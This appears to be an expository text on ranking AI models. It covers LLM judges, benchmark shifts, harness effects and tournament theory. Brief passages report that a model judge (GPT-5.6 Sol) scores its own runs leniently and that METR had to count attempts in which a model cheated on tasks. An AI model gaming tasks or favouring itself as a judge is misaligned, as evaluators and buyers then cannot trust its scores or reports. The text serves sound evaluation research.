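*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) applied best-arm methods to machine translation, where human marking is expensive. Its simplest successful rule selects each model with probability proportional to 1 ÷ its current rank. With 15 models, the leader gets about 30% of the marking and the last model about 2%. Another rule picks the model whose next mark would most increase certainty about the ranking, so it stops marking a leader that is already far ahead.

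The researchers tested these rules on 290,000 existing human judgments from 37 translation competitions held between 2023 and 2025, simulating what would have happened if the organisers had stopped early. They measured how closely each resulting ranking agreed with the full ranking, giving most of the weight to the top places, with 1 as a perfect score. Equal allocation averaged 0.924, the rank-based rule 0.951 and the certainty rule 0.950. The gains were useful but modest, and because the study reused old data, it could not show how human markers respond to the changed mix of models. The organisers of the 2026 competition have since used adaptive allocation in live marking.

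Uneven allocation can also undo the benefit of shared questions. When Zouhar and colleagues put the easy items first and compared plain averages, the rank-based rule scored 0.849, compared with 0.873 for equal allocation. The weak models had been marked only on easy items, so they looked better than they were. Estimating each item's difficulty and filling in the missing marks raised the score to 0.903.

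The same researchers warn that markers who see more and more good translations may become stricter. This would have little effect on a comparison between two models marked at the same time, but it would lower both models' scores against a fixed threshold. Such a test also produces few marks for models outside the top places, so an agency that later wants to apply a minimum standard has to collect more data if that standard falls in the middle of the pool.

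### Strengths without a zero point

Many tests of language models record only which of two answers was better. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns these wins and losses into one strength per model:

**chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))**

If A has a strength of 1 and B has a strength of 0, A wins 73% of the time. The same is true if their strengths are 101 and 100, because only the difference enters the formula. Adding a constant to every strength leaves all the predictions unchanged, so no amount of data can determine the constant. Software usually sets it by convention, for example by making the strengths average zero.

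Elo ratings, used in chess and on AI leaderboards, are the same strengths on a different scale. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, whether the ratings are 1,100 and 1,000 or 2,100 and 2,000. A rating therefore measures a model only relative to the others, although it can look like an absolute measurement. If every model on a leaderboard became equally worse at remembering drug allergies, their ratings could stay the same.

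The hospital could add letters from its doctors as a fourth contestant to give the scale a fixed point. The results would then show how often each model's letters beat the doctors', a standard the hospital understands. Public leaderboards based on votes rarely include such a contestant, and they have other weaknesses, such as that someone can submit duplicates of one model.

### Judges that prefer in circles

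The formula also assumes that if a judge prefers A to B and B to C, it will prefer A to C. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* using AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model judge compares each candidate's answers with those of one fixed baseline model.

Researchers tested four groups of three models for cycles, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles appeared on 4% to 8% of the instructions, most often when the three models were similar in quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, they appeared on 21% to 23%. A judge that chose at random between each pair would produce cycles 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely more consistent than chance. Both judges are old, and the percentages probably don't apply to current ones. But *Who can we trust?* (2026), which combines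 comparisons from several model judges, still describes cycles as a pervasive problem.

Cycles on single instructions matter less when a tester combines results from many instructions. Xu and colleagues found no cycles between models overall when GPT-4-Turbo judged every pair of answers in both orders and they averaged the results. They found a few when it judged each pair in only one random order, because its choice depended partly on which answer came first.

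A milder inconsistency remained even when each pair was judged in both orders. A's margin over C did not always fit its margin over B and B's margin over C, so the ranking changed with the choice of baseline. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry strengths reduced the problem. For 20 models, the rank correlation with human votes on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. This small improvement requires many more comparisons, although the paper also proposes a method that places a new model among 20 with about five matches.

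### Pairwise and single-answer grading

Whether a model judge is more biased when it compares two answers or when it grades each one alone seems to depend on whether the answers are ordinary or deceptive. The evidence looks contradictory when these two kinds of answers are grouped together.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, checked model judges against human preferences on two datasets, one with 1,131 judgments on ordinary pairs of answers and one with 319 pairs in which one answer looks polished but doesn't follow the instruction. In the single-answer condition, the judge graded each answer separately, and the answer with the higher grade won.

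| Judge | Ordinary pairs, single grades | Ordinary pairs, direct comparison | Deceptive pairs, single grades | Deceptive pairs, direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 61% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 55% | 68% | 83% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 67% | 78% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 69% | 88% | 86% |

Direct comparison matched human judgments more often than grading answers separately on ordinary pairs, but less often on deceptive ones. Part of its advantage on ordinary pairs may come from ties, because a judge that gives whole-number grades often gives the same grade to two answers that differ slightly in quality. On deceptive pairs, its disadvantage was 16 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge but only two with GPT-4o, so it may be even smaller with newer judges.

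The judges often identified the flaw but chose the flawed answer anyway. Jeong and colleagues read the judge's written reasons in 100 cases where it had chosen wrongly. In 64 of them, it had correctly described the weakness of the worse answer. Having the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing the two raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the deceptive pairs from 36% to 54% but left GPT-4o's almost unchanged.

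Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured how easily style can change a verdict. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering, and asked again. The judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers directly, but in only 9% when it graded each one separately. All four judges were open-weight models, and the larger ones did not do clearly better.

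A grade that seldom changes may still be inaccurate, since the judge could be equally insensitive to real improvements. Tripathi and colleagues say that this experiment measures whether verdicts change, not whether they are correct. A second experiment gives better support for single grades. They created pairs in which both answers followed every formatting instruction, so the right verdict was a tie. With single grades, the judges gave ties in 85% to 93% of cases. In direct comparisons they did so in only 2% to 7%, even though the prompt offered a tie as an option.

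Single grades also have weaknesses. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier work in which adversarial answers fooled single-answer grading more easily than pairwise comparison, the opposite of what Jeong and colleagues found. The two results may concern different kinds of deception, since an answer designed to get a high grade won't necessarily look good next to another answer. *Who can we trust?* cites other studies in which pairwise verdicts were more stable than single grades and closer to human judgment.

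For a hospital choosing between two good models, it is probably better to have the judge compare their letters directly, in both orders, provided it first examines each letter separately. Grading each letter on its own is a useful check if a developer has had a reason to polish its letters for the judge. Neither method shows that a doctor would accept a letter with a particular grade.

### Three judges and a pass mark of 8

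Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) show in *K-Bench* how much a threshold can depend on the judge. They all work for K-Dense, a company that runs an AI agent for scientists, and the benchmark consists of requests from the company's own users. K-Dense did not develop any of the models, but it designed the test and scoring rubric and configured the harness.

In August 2026 the researchers ran nine models on the same 178 requests in the same harness, which made 1,602 runs. Three model judges (GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Grok 4.5 from xAI and Qwen3.8 Max from Alibaba) scored every run from 0 to 10 without being told which model had produced it. A score of 8 means that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 were also among the nine models tested.

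The judges agreed closely on the order of the models but disagreed about how high to score them. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.955. The table shows the average scores the judges gave to the top five models and to all nine.

| Model | Judge: GPT-5.6 Sol | Judge: Grok 4.5 | Judge: Qwen3.8 Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 8.01 | 8.20 |
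| Claude Opus 5 | 6.40 | 8.15 | 8.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.17 | 7.49 | 7.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.15 | 7.54 | 7.81 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.15 | 7.26 | 7.46 |
| All nine models | 5.37 | 6.24 | 6.38 |

A selector who required an average score of 8 would accept two models with Grok 4.5 or Qwen3.8 Max as the judge and none with GPT-5.6 Sol. Lowering the threshold to 7.5 doesn't remove the disagreement, because the selector would then accept one, three or four models, depending on which of the three judges in the table scored them.

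The W of 0.955 also overstates how reliable the ranking is for choosing the best model. All three judges ranked the same four models last, in the same order, which raises W. For the top five alone, the averages in the table give a W of only about 0.73.

Most of that disagreement comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was the strictest judge overall but scored its own runs much less strictly. Brueckner and colleagues measured this bias by taking the gap between a judge's score for its own runs and its average score for the other models, then subtracting the same gap in the other two judges' scores. The result was 0.83 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.11 for Grok 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked Luna, another OpenAI model, second, while the other judges ranked it fourth. The researchers could not tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol recognised a familiar style or simply assessed quality differently.

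This bias changed which model won. GPT-5.6 Sol rated itself 1.50 points ahead of Claude Opus 5, whereas Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8 Max put Claude Opus 5 ahead by 0.14 and 0.09 points. Averaged over the three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 0.42 points, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.64.

That interval comes from a paired comparison, in which the same judge scored both models on the same request. Pairing removes the effects of the request's difficulty and the judge's general strictness, but not a judge's tendency to favour or mark down one particular model. Adding more requests would only make the biased average more precise. Brueckner and colleagues therefore treat first place as unresolved, even though the interval looks decisive. They recommend keeping the models being compared off the judging panel, or adding enough neutral judges to outvote them.

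GPT-5.6 Sol was stricter with some models than with others, so adding the same amount to all its scores doesn't correct them either. On average, it scored 0.94 points lower than the other two judges. Adding 0.94 to all its scores would put Claude Opus 5 at 7.34, still well below the 8.15 and 8.29 from the other judges, and would raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score for itself to 8.84.

The set of requests also depended on which models were compared. The researchers had drawn 200 user sessions but dropped the 22 that at least one model refused. This kept the comparison fair, because every model faced the same requests. But adding a more cautious tenth model could have removed more requests and changed the average scores of the other nine. A score that a selector compares with a fixed threshold should not depend on which other models are tested.

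No human scored any of the runs, so nobody knows which judge's scores are closest to a scientist's. If the differences between a scientist's and a judge's scores for the same run have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, having a scientist score 36 runs would show the judge's average offset to within about half a point. The runs would have to come from several models, because a judge that scores one model accurately can be nearly two points too strict on another.

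## Whether rankings survive a change of benchmark

A judge that scores one model accurately and another nearly two points too low can rank them in the wrong order, and so can a flawed test. In the simple model, the common shock c is an error that moves every score by the same amount, but few benchmark flaws affect every model equally. If a faulty checklist lowers one model's score by twelve points and another's by nine, the gap between them is off by three points.

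### Unequal sensitivity to a flaw

The sum can allow for this by giving each model a sensitivity, s, that multiplies the shock:

**score = g + d + s × c + e**

Sensitivities average 1 across the pool, so c is now the shock to an average model. Subtracting one score from another still removes g, but it removes c only if the two models are equally sensitive. Leaving noise aside, a weaker model B overtakes a stronger model A when:

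**(s of B − s of A) × c > d of A − d of B**

The two models swap places when the flaw lowers the better model's score more than the other's, and this extra loss (the shock times the difference in sensitivity) exceeds the quality gap.

The hospital's faulty checklist lowers an average model's score by 12 points because it requires a detail that many records lack. Model A loses more points than Model B because it leaves the line out when information is missing, while Model B often writes "not recorded", which sometimes earns the points.

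| Model | True quality | Sensitivity | Effect of the flaw | Score without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 1.10 | −13.2 | 81.8 |
| B | 94 | 0.95 | −11.4 | 82.6 |
| C | 87 | 0.95 | −11.4 | 75.6 |

The sensitivities of A and B differ by 0.15, which shifts their relative scores by 1.8 points when the shock is 12. A is only one point better than B in quality, so B ranks first. Model C is eight points worse than A and could overtake it only if its sensitivity were lower by more than 0.67. An uneven flaw can therefore reverse the order of models close in quality while leaving the order of models far apart unchanged.

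Ranking still works well when models differ moderately in sensitivity. In the earlier example of ten candidates with no shared quality and a common shock with a standard deviation of 1, the top-ranked model had an average true quality of 1.38. If sensitivity has a standard deviation of 0.5, that average falls to about 1.27, which is still above the 1.17 average from using a threshold when every model was equally sensitive.

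### A second ImageNet test

The best-known evidence on how evenly a change of test affects models comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and researchers competed on it throughout the 2010s. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check them using the original instructions. They then ran more than 60 existing models on the new images. The table shows five of these models.

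| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new test, a drop the researchers equate with about five years of progress. A threshold of 75% would have accepted at least 30 models on the original test and none on the new one. The models' ranking barely changed. The swaps at the top involved models within half a point of each other, and the new scores were uncertain by almost a point either way, so chance could easily have caused these swaps.

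A small difference in how people filtered the photographs likely lowered every model's accuracy by more than ten points. Recht and colleagues could restore the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their correctly labelled images. The newest models lost the least accuracy, which is evidence against another explanation the researchers considered, that a decade of tuning on the same test images had inflated the old scores. In that case the newest models should have lost the most, since their developers had the most opportunity to tune them.

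Sensitivity therefore wasn't equal, but it followed quality. A straight line fits the results well:

**new ImageNet accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points**

Because the slope is above 1, a model that scored ten points higher than another on the original test scored about eleven points higher on the new one. If every model fell exactly on the line, any positive slope would preserve their order, however much the scores dropped. The order can change only because models scatter around the line.

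The researchers did the same for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten categories, with a new test set of 2,000 images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points, and the slope of new accuracy against original accuracy was 1.69. The best model dropped from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method dropped from 85.6% to 73.1%. The order of the models again stayed nearly the same.

Such uneven drops make it unreliable to correct for a harder test using a single reference model. On ImageNet the correction works fairly well. ResNet-152 lost 11.3 points, and adding those back to PNASNet's new score gives 83.5%, close to its original 82.9%. On CIFAR-10, a mid-ranking model lost 8.3 points, and adding those to the best model's new score of 95.5% gives an impossible 103.8%. Anyone who wants to carry a threshold from one test to the next needs reference models across the whole range of quality, to estimate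 a line relating the two sets of scores and not just a constant shift.

### A deliberately different dataset

*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) tests rankings harder than a careful copy of a benchmark does. Its dataset matches ImageNet in scale, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 images in each, but differs in almost everything else. The categories are different and mostly unrelated to one another. The images come from a huge collection of web pictures. Software chose them by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, and no person checked the results, so many labels are wrong.

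The researchers trained nine model designs from scratch on the new data, choosing designs that had marked advances on ImageNet, from AlexNet in 2012 to recent ones. They gave every design the same tuning budget, fixed in advance, to avoid biasing the results towards the order they already knew. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets. Each design's improvement over AlexNet, as a ratio, was also almost the same on both, with a correlation of 0.99.

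This is strong evidence that the designs that ranked higher on ImageNet were better in general, not just better suited to ImageNet. It is weaker evidence for someone choosing between finished products, because Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every design for the new task, which a hospital buying a model can't do. The nine designs were also milestones from about a decade of research, so most of the gaps between them were large. When the researchers trained the designs on CIFAR-10, several of the best had overlapping error bars.

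ImageNet rankings are a poorer guide to how models rank on datasets less like ordinary photographs. *LOVM* (2023), a study of how to choose a vision model for a new task, used ImageNet rank as a simple baseline. Because this baseline gives the same order for every dataset, it missed changes in order between datasets. Salaudeen and Hardt likewise cite earlier work in which rankings were not fully preserved on some smaller and older datasets, although the correlation with ImageNet accuracy remained strong.

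### Restricting the claim to rankings

Freiesleben and Zezulka use this evidence to argue that people should draw conclusions about rankings from ImageNet but be cautious about absolute error rates. They divide the claim that ImageNet measures progress in image classification into three inferences: from the test images to similar images, from ImageNet to other benchmarks, and from benchmarks to the task itself. Each inference needs its own evidence, and the argument fails if any of them fails.

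Accuracy drops sharply after even small changes in the data, so error rates on one benchmark don't reliably predict error rates on another. Rankings carry over much better. Either measure may still misrepresent how well a model does the task itself. About 20% of ImageNet images have more than one plausible label, but the answer key gives only one. The official scoring allows five guesses to compensate, so a model gets full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer if one guess is "miniature schnauzer", even if the other four are "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan".

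The restriction matters little to a researcher who wants to know whether a new design is better than an old one, but it matters to a buyer with a pass mark, because a model that scores 80% on ImageNet might score 70% or much less on the buyer's own photographs. The argument also doesn't automatically apply to language models, because no two developers train them on the same data, as they do with ImageNet classifiers.

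### Tests that define the task differently

Language benchmarks can differ in what they count as a right answer. In coreference resolution, a program has to find the expressions in a text that refer to the same thing, such as "Marie Curie" and "she". Porada, Olteanu and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models*, examined seven English datasets and found that they define this task differently.

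Porada and colleagues found that models for coreference, the task of linking words that refer to the same thing, systematically fail on cases where the test's definition of coreference differs from the one in their training data. For example, one passage about melting permafrost mentions "trees" twice in a general sense. PreCo, a dataset built from English comprehension exams, links the two mentions, but OntoNotes, built largely from news and conversations, usually doesn't link general nouns of this kind. A leading program trained on OntoNotes did not link them, which was a mistake by PreCo's answer key but consistent with what the program had learned. The datasets also differ over verbs, and over whether "he" and "the teacher" corefer in "he is the teacher".

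Moving from OntoNotes to PreCo therefore greatly lowers the score of a program trained on OntoNotes but doesn't lower the score of one trained on PreCo. The two could easily swap places without either being better at following a text. Whoever is choosing a model has to decide which benchmark's definition of coreference suits the purpose before any ranking means much.

The mix of questions can change a model's score even when the definition stays the same. In *Benchmark Transparency*, Kovatchev and Lease (2024) sorted the questions in two language benchmarks by properties such as difficulty, ambiguity and disagreement among human labellers, and split each test into ten slices from low to high. On SQuAD, a reading test, they compared 125 models whose overall scores ranged from 77 to 92. The standard deviation of a model's score was 12.5 points across the difficulty slices, almost as large as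 the gap between the worst and best models, compared with 1.2 points across random slices. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, difficulty moved scores by 21 points.

Kovatchev and Lease report that rankings also changed more than chance would explain. Their slices are extreme, since nobody would publish a benchmark made only of its hardest tenth. The figures therefore show how much the mix of items can affect results, not how much it usually does.

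### Unequal preparation

Some of today's language models may also have been trained on more material resembling the test than others. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from cheating, in which a developer contaminates the test by training a model on the test questions themselves. A developer who includes many other multiple-choice science questions in the training data has done nothing wrong, but the model will do better on a multiple-choice science test than an equally able model that has rarely seen the format. Some developers do this to raise their scores, but it can also happen unintentionally.

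In the formula, c is the penalty for an unfamiliar task, and a well-prepared model has a sensitivity near zero. Better models are not necessarily better prepared, so the ranking can change with the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that differences in preparation may explain why one family of models seems superior to another. To give every model the same preparation, they propose fine-tuning each one (training it further on a smaller set of examples) with the same task-relevant data before the test.

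Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how fine-tuning models before testing them affects their rankings. They fine-tuned each of 61 models separately on the training questions of each of 24 benchmarks, then tested all 1,464 resulting models. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. The average tau across pairs of benchmarks was 0.52 for the models as supplied and 0.76 after fine-tuning. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in opposite orders in 24% of cases on average before fine-tuning and 12% after.

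Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84. At 0.55, someone choosing a model only for mathematics could have got quite different rankings from the two benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that the agreement between rankings is not just a result of fine-tuning making models alike. They measured how well each model predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning. For base models, which have had no training in following instructions, the order on this measure matched the later benchmark rankings well (tau = 0.78), so the fine-tuned scores seem to reflect something the models already had. The match was weaker for models with instruction training (tau = 0.51).

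The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. The researchers excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, and the method may work worst on those benchmarks. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which made many of the pairs very unequal and easy to order. The study did not include the most capable commercial models, some of whose providers don't easily allow fine-tuning.

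The method also depends on suitable training data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on the same test varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. They propose an alternative that needs only one question with a known answer. They first train the model on that question so that it learns the format. They then train it on the test questions without the answers, rewarding each response that matches the model's most frequent answer. With this method, accuracy varied by less than one point depending on which question they used in the first step.

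Wang and Heckel applied it to a mathematics model and several versions that other teams had fine-tuned for better reasoning. In published scores, those versions led the original by an average of 27 points. After every model had been trained for the test, the lead almost vanished, although versions trained on a stronger model's output kept an advantage. Part of the change may come from how the scores were obtained, because the 27-point average combines results from different teams' papers, while Wang and Heckel produced the later scores themselves.

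Their interpretation, that the gains were mostly familiarity with the task, is plausible, but the practice may instead have taught the original model the same skill that the other teams' training had taught their versions. Either way, the lead was real for anyone who planned to use the models as supplied. If the hospital will install a model unchanged, it should rank the candidates by the letters they write now. If it plans to fine-tune the winner on thousands of its own past letters, the ranking after equal preparation is more useful.

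Equal preparation can also change which models pass a threshold. Wang and Heckel tested models on MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark of real hospital cases in which the model must reach a diagnosis from the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and scans. Base models scored low before practice, but afterward their accuracy was comparable to that of doctors. A pass mark applied to the first scores would have rejected models that needed only a little adaptation.

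### Rankings across harnesses

Models tested as agents also differ in how well they work with a particular harness, which Hardy and colleagues call the interaction between model and harness. This interaction can change the models' ranking, unlike an effect that all the models share.

Rankings of finished products, each a model in its own harness, were reliable, with scores between 0.935 and 0.994 on nine agent benchmarks. Rankings of the underlying models were much less reliable, as the earlier calculation of W showed. To see why, the researchers estimated how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks would match under two randomly chosen harnesses. The estimate was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests reproducing published research, but only 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests web browsing. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks cover only two harnesses.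 The interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost zero to 0.58.

More tasks can't repair this. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models would still have an upper limit:

**limit = var(model) ÷ (var(model) + var(interaction) ÷ number of harnesses)**

If the two variances are equal, the limit on reliability is 0.50 with one harness, 0.67 with two and 0.80 with four. On Online-Mind2Web, unlimited tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

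Spreading the same number of tasks over several benchmarks helps more. Hardy and colleagues project that this would raise reliability from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine, for someone who wants a model that is good at many kinds of agent work. They also checked their adjusted model estimates against four benchmarks left out of the analysis. The average tau was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of each model's scores. Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

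A hospital that plans to build its own harness should test the leading candidates in it, because a public ranking may reflect a harness the hospital won't use.

### How far current scores move

Results from 2026 show how much the choice of harness can change a model's score. The ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working context. A 90% threshold would reject the model in the first harness and accept it in the second. The order of models might also change, depending on how much the others would gain from harnesses suited to them, but two scores for one model aren't enough to tell.

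Scoring rules can matter even more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. The choice of rule wouldn't affect the estimate for a model that never cheated, so such a model with a horizon of 30 hours would rank above Sol under the strictest rule and below it under the other two. The three estimates don't show whether any actual model changed places with Sol, but the range is wide enough that one could have.

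Broken tasks may or may not change a ranking. OpenAI estimated in an audit that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, are broken. If no model can pass a broken task, a model that solves 80% of the sound tasks scores 56%, and one that solves 70% scores 49%. The order stays the same and the gap shrinks from ten points to seven, but a threshold of 60% would reject both models. If some models pass broken tasks because they saw the expected solutions in training, the order may change too. The estimated share of broken tasks doesn't show which of these happened, so a tester would have to remove those tasks and rank the models again.

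### When scores reach the ceiling

An easy test can hide differences between models even if it contains no errors. Suppose one model leads another by one unit on the log-odds scale. If the weaker model answers 50% of the questions correctly, the stronger one answers 73% correctly. The gap then equals 1.96 standard errors with about 30 separate questions for each model. If the weaker model answers 98% correctly, the same lead puts the stronger one at only 99.3%, and reaching 1.96 standard errors takes about 660 questions per model. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it has become this easy for most good models, as MNIST has.

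Mistakes in the answer key make rankings less reliable, especially when models make few mistakes of their own. On a test of 1,000 questions with 30 wrong answers in the key, a perfect model scores 97.0%. A model that gets 98% of the other 970 questions right, and has learned 20 of the 30 wrong answers from its training data, scores 97.1% and ranks above the perfect model.

By 2020, ImageNet scores seem to have become less reliable for ranking the best models. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' scores under the original labels with their scores under new, more careful ones. The two sets of scores rose together along a straight line for the weaker half of the models, but the relationship was weaker for the stronger half. Several models already agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did. For models at that level, an extra point on the original test could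 come from copying the labellers' mistakes, so someone choosing a model would do better to treat the leaders as tied until a harder test separates them.

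## What tournament theory predicts

So far, the quality of the candidates has been fixed before the test. But people who know how an employer will judge them can respond by working more or less. A sales representative may work harder for a bonus, and how much harder depends on whether the bonus goes to the best seller or to everyone who reaches a quota. Economists have studied such responses since about 1980 under the name tournament theory. A tournament is any scheme that rewards people by rank rather than by level of output, such as a competition for promotion.

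Most tournament theory is about which rule makes people work hardest for a given prize and amount of risk. A rule can be good at motivating effort but bad at picking the best person, or the reverse.

### Effort in a two-person tournament

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, set out the basic model. Suppose that two equally able sales representatives, A and B, work in similar territories of the same region. The sales of each have three parts:

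**output = effort + own luck + common luck**

A salesperson's own luck, the individual noise e of the earlier sections, might be a large customer who happens to move into the territory. Common luck, the common shock c, is the state of the regional economy, which raises or lowers both salespeople's results by the same amount. The employer sees only the sales figures. It sets two payments in advance and gives the larger one to whoever sells more, regardless of the size of the lead.

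Common luck cancels, as c does in any ranking, so A wins if:

**A's effort − B's effort > B's own luck − A's own luck**

The right-hand side is the luck difference. When both work equally hard, a little extra effort changes the winner only if the luck difference is very close to zero, because otherwise one of them wins by a clear margin. The density of the luck difference at zero measures how likely such a close result is, so it is also the rate at which extra effort raises the chance of winning.

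Multiplying that rate by the prize gap, the difference between the two payments, gives the expected gain from a little more effort. Each representative keeps adding effort until this gain only just covers the cost:

**prize gap × density of the luck difference at zero = marginal cost of effort**

Only the gap between the payments affects effort. Their general level affects whether anyone wants to take part.

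Suppose now that own luck is normally distributed with standard deviation s. The luck difference then has a standard deviation of s√2, and its density at zero is 1 ÷ (s√2 × √(2π)), or about 0.28 ÷ s. When s is 1, a small increase in effort raises the chance of winning at a rate of 0.28 per unit of effort. If the prize gap is 4 and effort costs half its square, so the marginal cost equals the effort itself, each representative chooses an effort of 1.13. Doubling s halves that effort, because luck then decides more of the contests.

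### The same prize for reaching a threshold

The employer could instead give the larger payment to anyone whose sales reach a threshold, set at the output it expects from the effort people choose. Common luck no longer cancels, because the threshold doesn't move with the economy. If the standard deviation of common luck is k, that of the combined luck is √(s² + k²), and extra effort raises the chance of passing at a rate of about 0.40 ÷ √(s² + k²).

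The table compares the two rules when s is 1. Its last two columns give the prize gap that produces efficient effort when a unit of output is worth 1. Effort is efficient when the cost of the last unit of effort equals the value of the output it adds.

| Common luck (k) | Rate in the tournament | Rate under the threshold | Gap needed, tournament | Gap needed, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
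| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 3.5 | 5.6 |

For the same prize gap, a tournament motivates more than a fixed threshold only when k exceeds s. This is the same condition under which two models on shared questions were easier to compare with each other than with a threshold.

An employer can make up for a weak incentive by widening the gap between the larger and smaller payments. Lazear and Rosen prove that if people don't mind risk, a tournament, a threshold and a piece rate (a fixed payment per unit of output) can all produce efficient effort. Under both the tournament and the threshold, each person gets the larger payment half the time, so a wider gap mainly makes income less certain. Whether one rule is better than the other therefore depends on how much people dislike risk, or on a limit to the prizes.

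Seeing which of two people did better is often easier than measuring how much each produced, and Lazear and Rosen suggest this as one reason companies use tournaments for managers but pay salespeople by output. Tournament theory also helps explain why someone's salary might triple on the day they are promoted from vice-president to president, even though their skill hasn't tripled. The prospect of the higher salary has motivated everyone who hoped to get the job.

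### What a colleague's results reveal

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when further information improves a contract with someone whose effort the employer cannot see. He restated the answer in his Nobel lecture. As Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, puts it, an additional signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about what the person did beyond what the person's output already shows. Write x for output and y for the signal. The signal is worthless if their joint distribution splits as follows:

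**f(x, y | effort) = g(x | effort) × h(y | x)**

Effort doesn't appear in the last term, so once the employer knows the output, the signal has nothing to add about effort.

His example is burglary insurance. If good locks make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much the burglars take, then a break-in is evidence about the locks but the size of the loss isn't. The insurer should therefore charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest of the loss.

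If two salespeople's territories share the same economy, one's sales help the employer work out how much of the other's poor result was bad luck. If none of their luck is shared, letting a colleague's sales affect pay only adds risk. Holmström drew this conclusion about groups of workers in a 1982 paper.

An employer can sometimes do better than ranking by adjusting for common luck and then using a threshold. In the example with s at 1 and k at 2, the best estimate of the common luck is 80% of the amount by which B's sales differ from expectation. If the employer subtracts this estimate from A's sales and compares the result with a threshold, the remaining luck has a standard deviation of 1.34. Effort then raises A's chance of the prize at a rate of 0.30, compared with 0.28 in the tournament and 0.18 with the unadjusted threshold. With nine colleagues' sales to estimate from, the rate rises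 to 0.38, close to the 0.40 that a threshold gives when there is no common luck. The 1982 paper shows that in standard cases of this kind, pay needs to depend only on a person's own output and the group's average.

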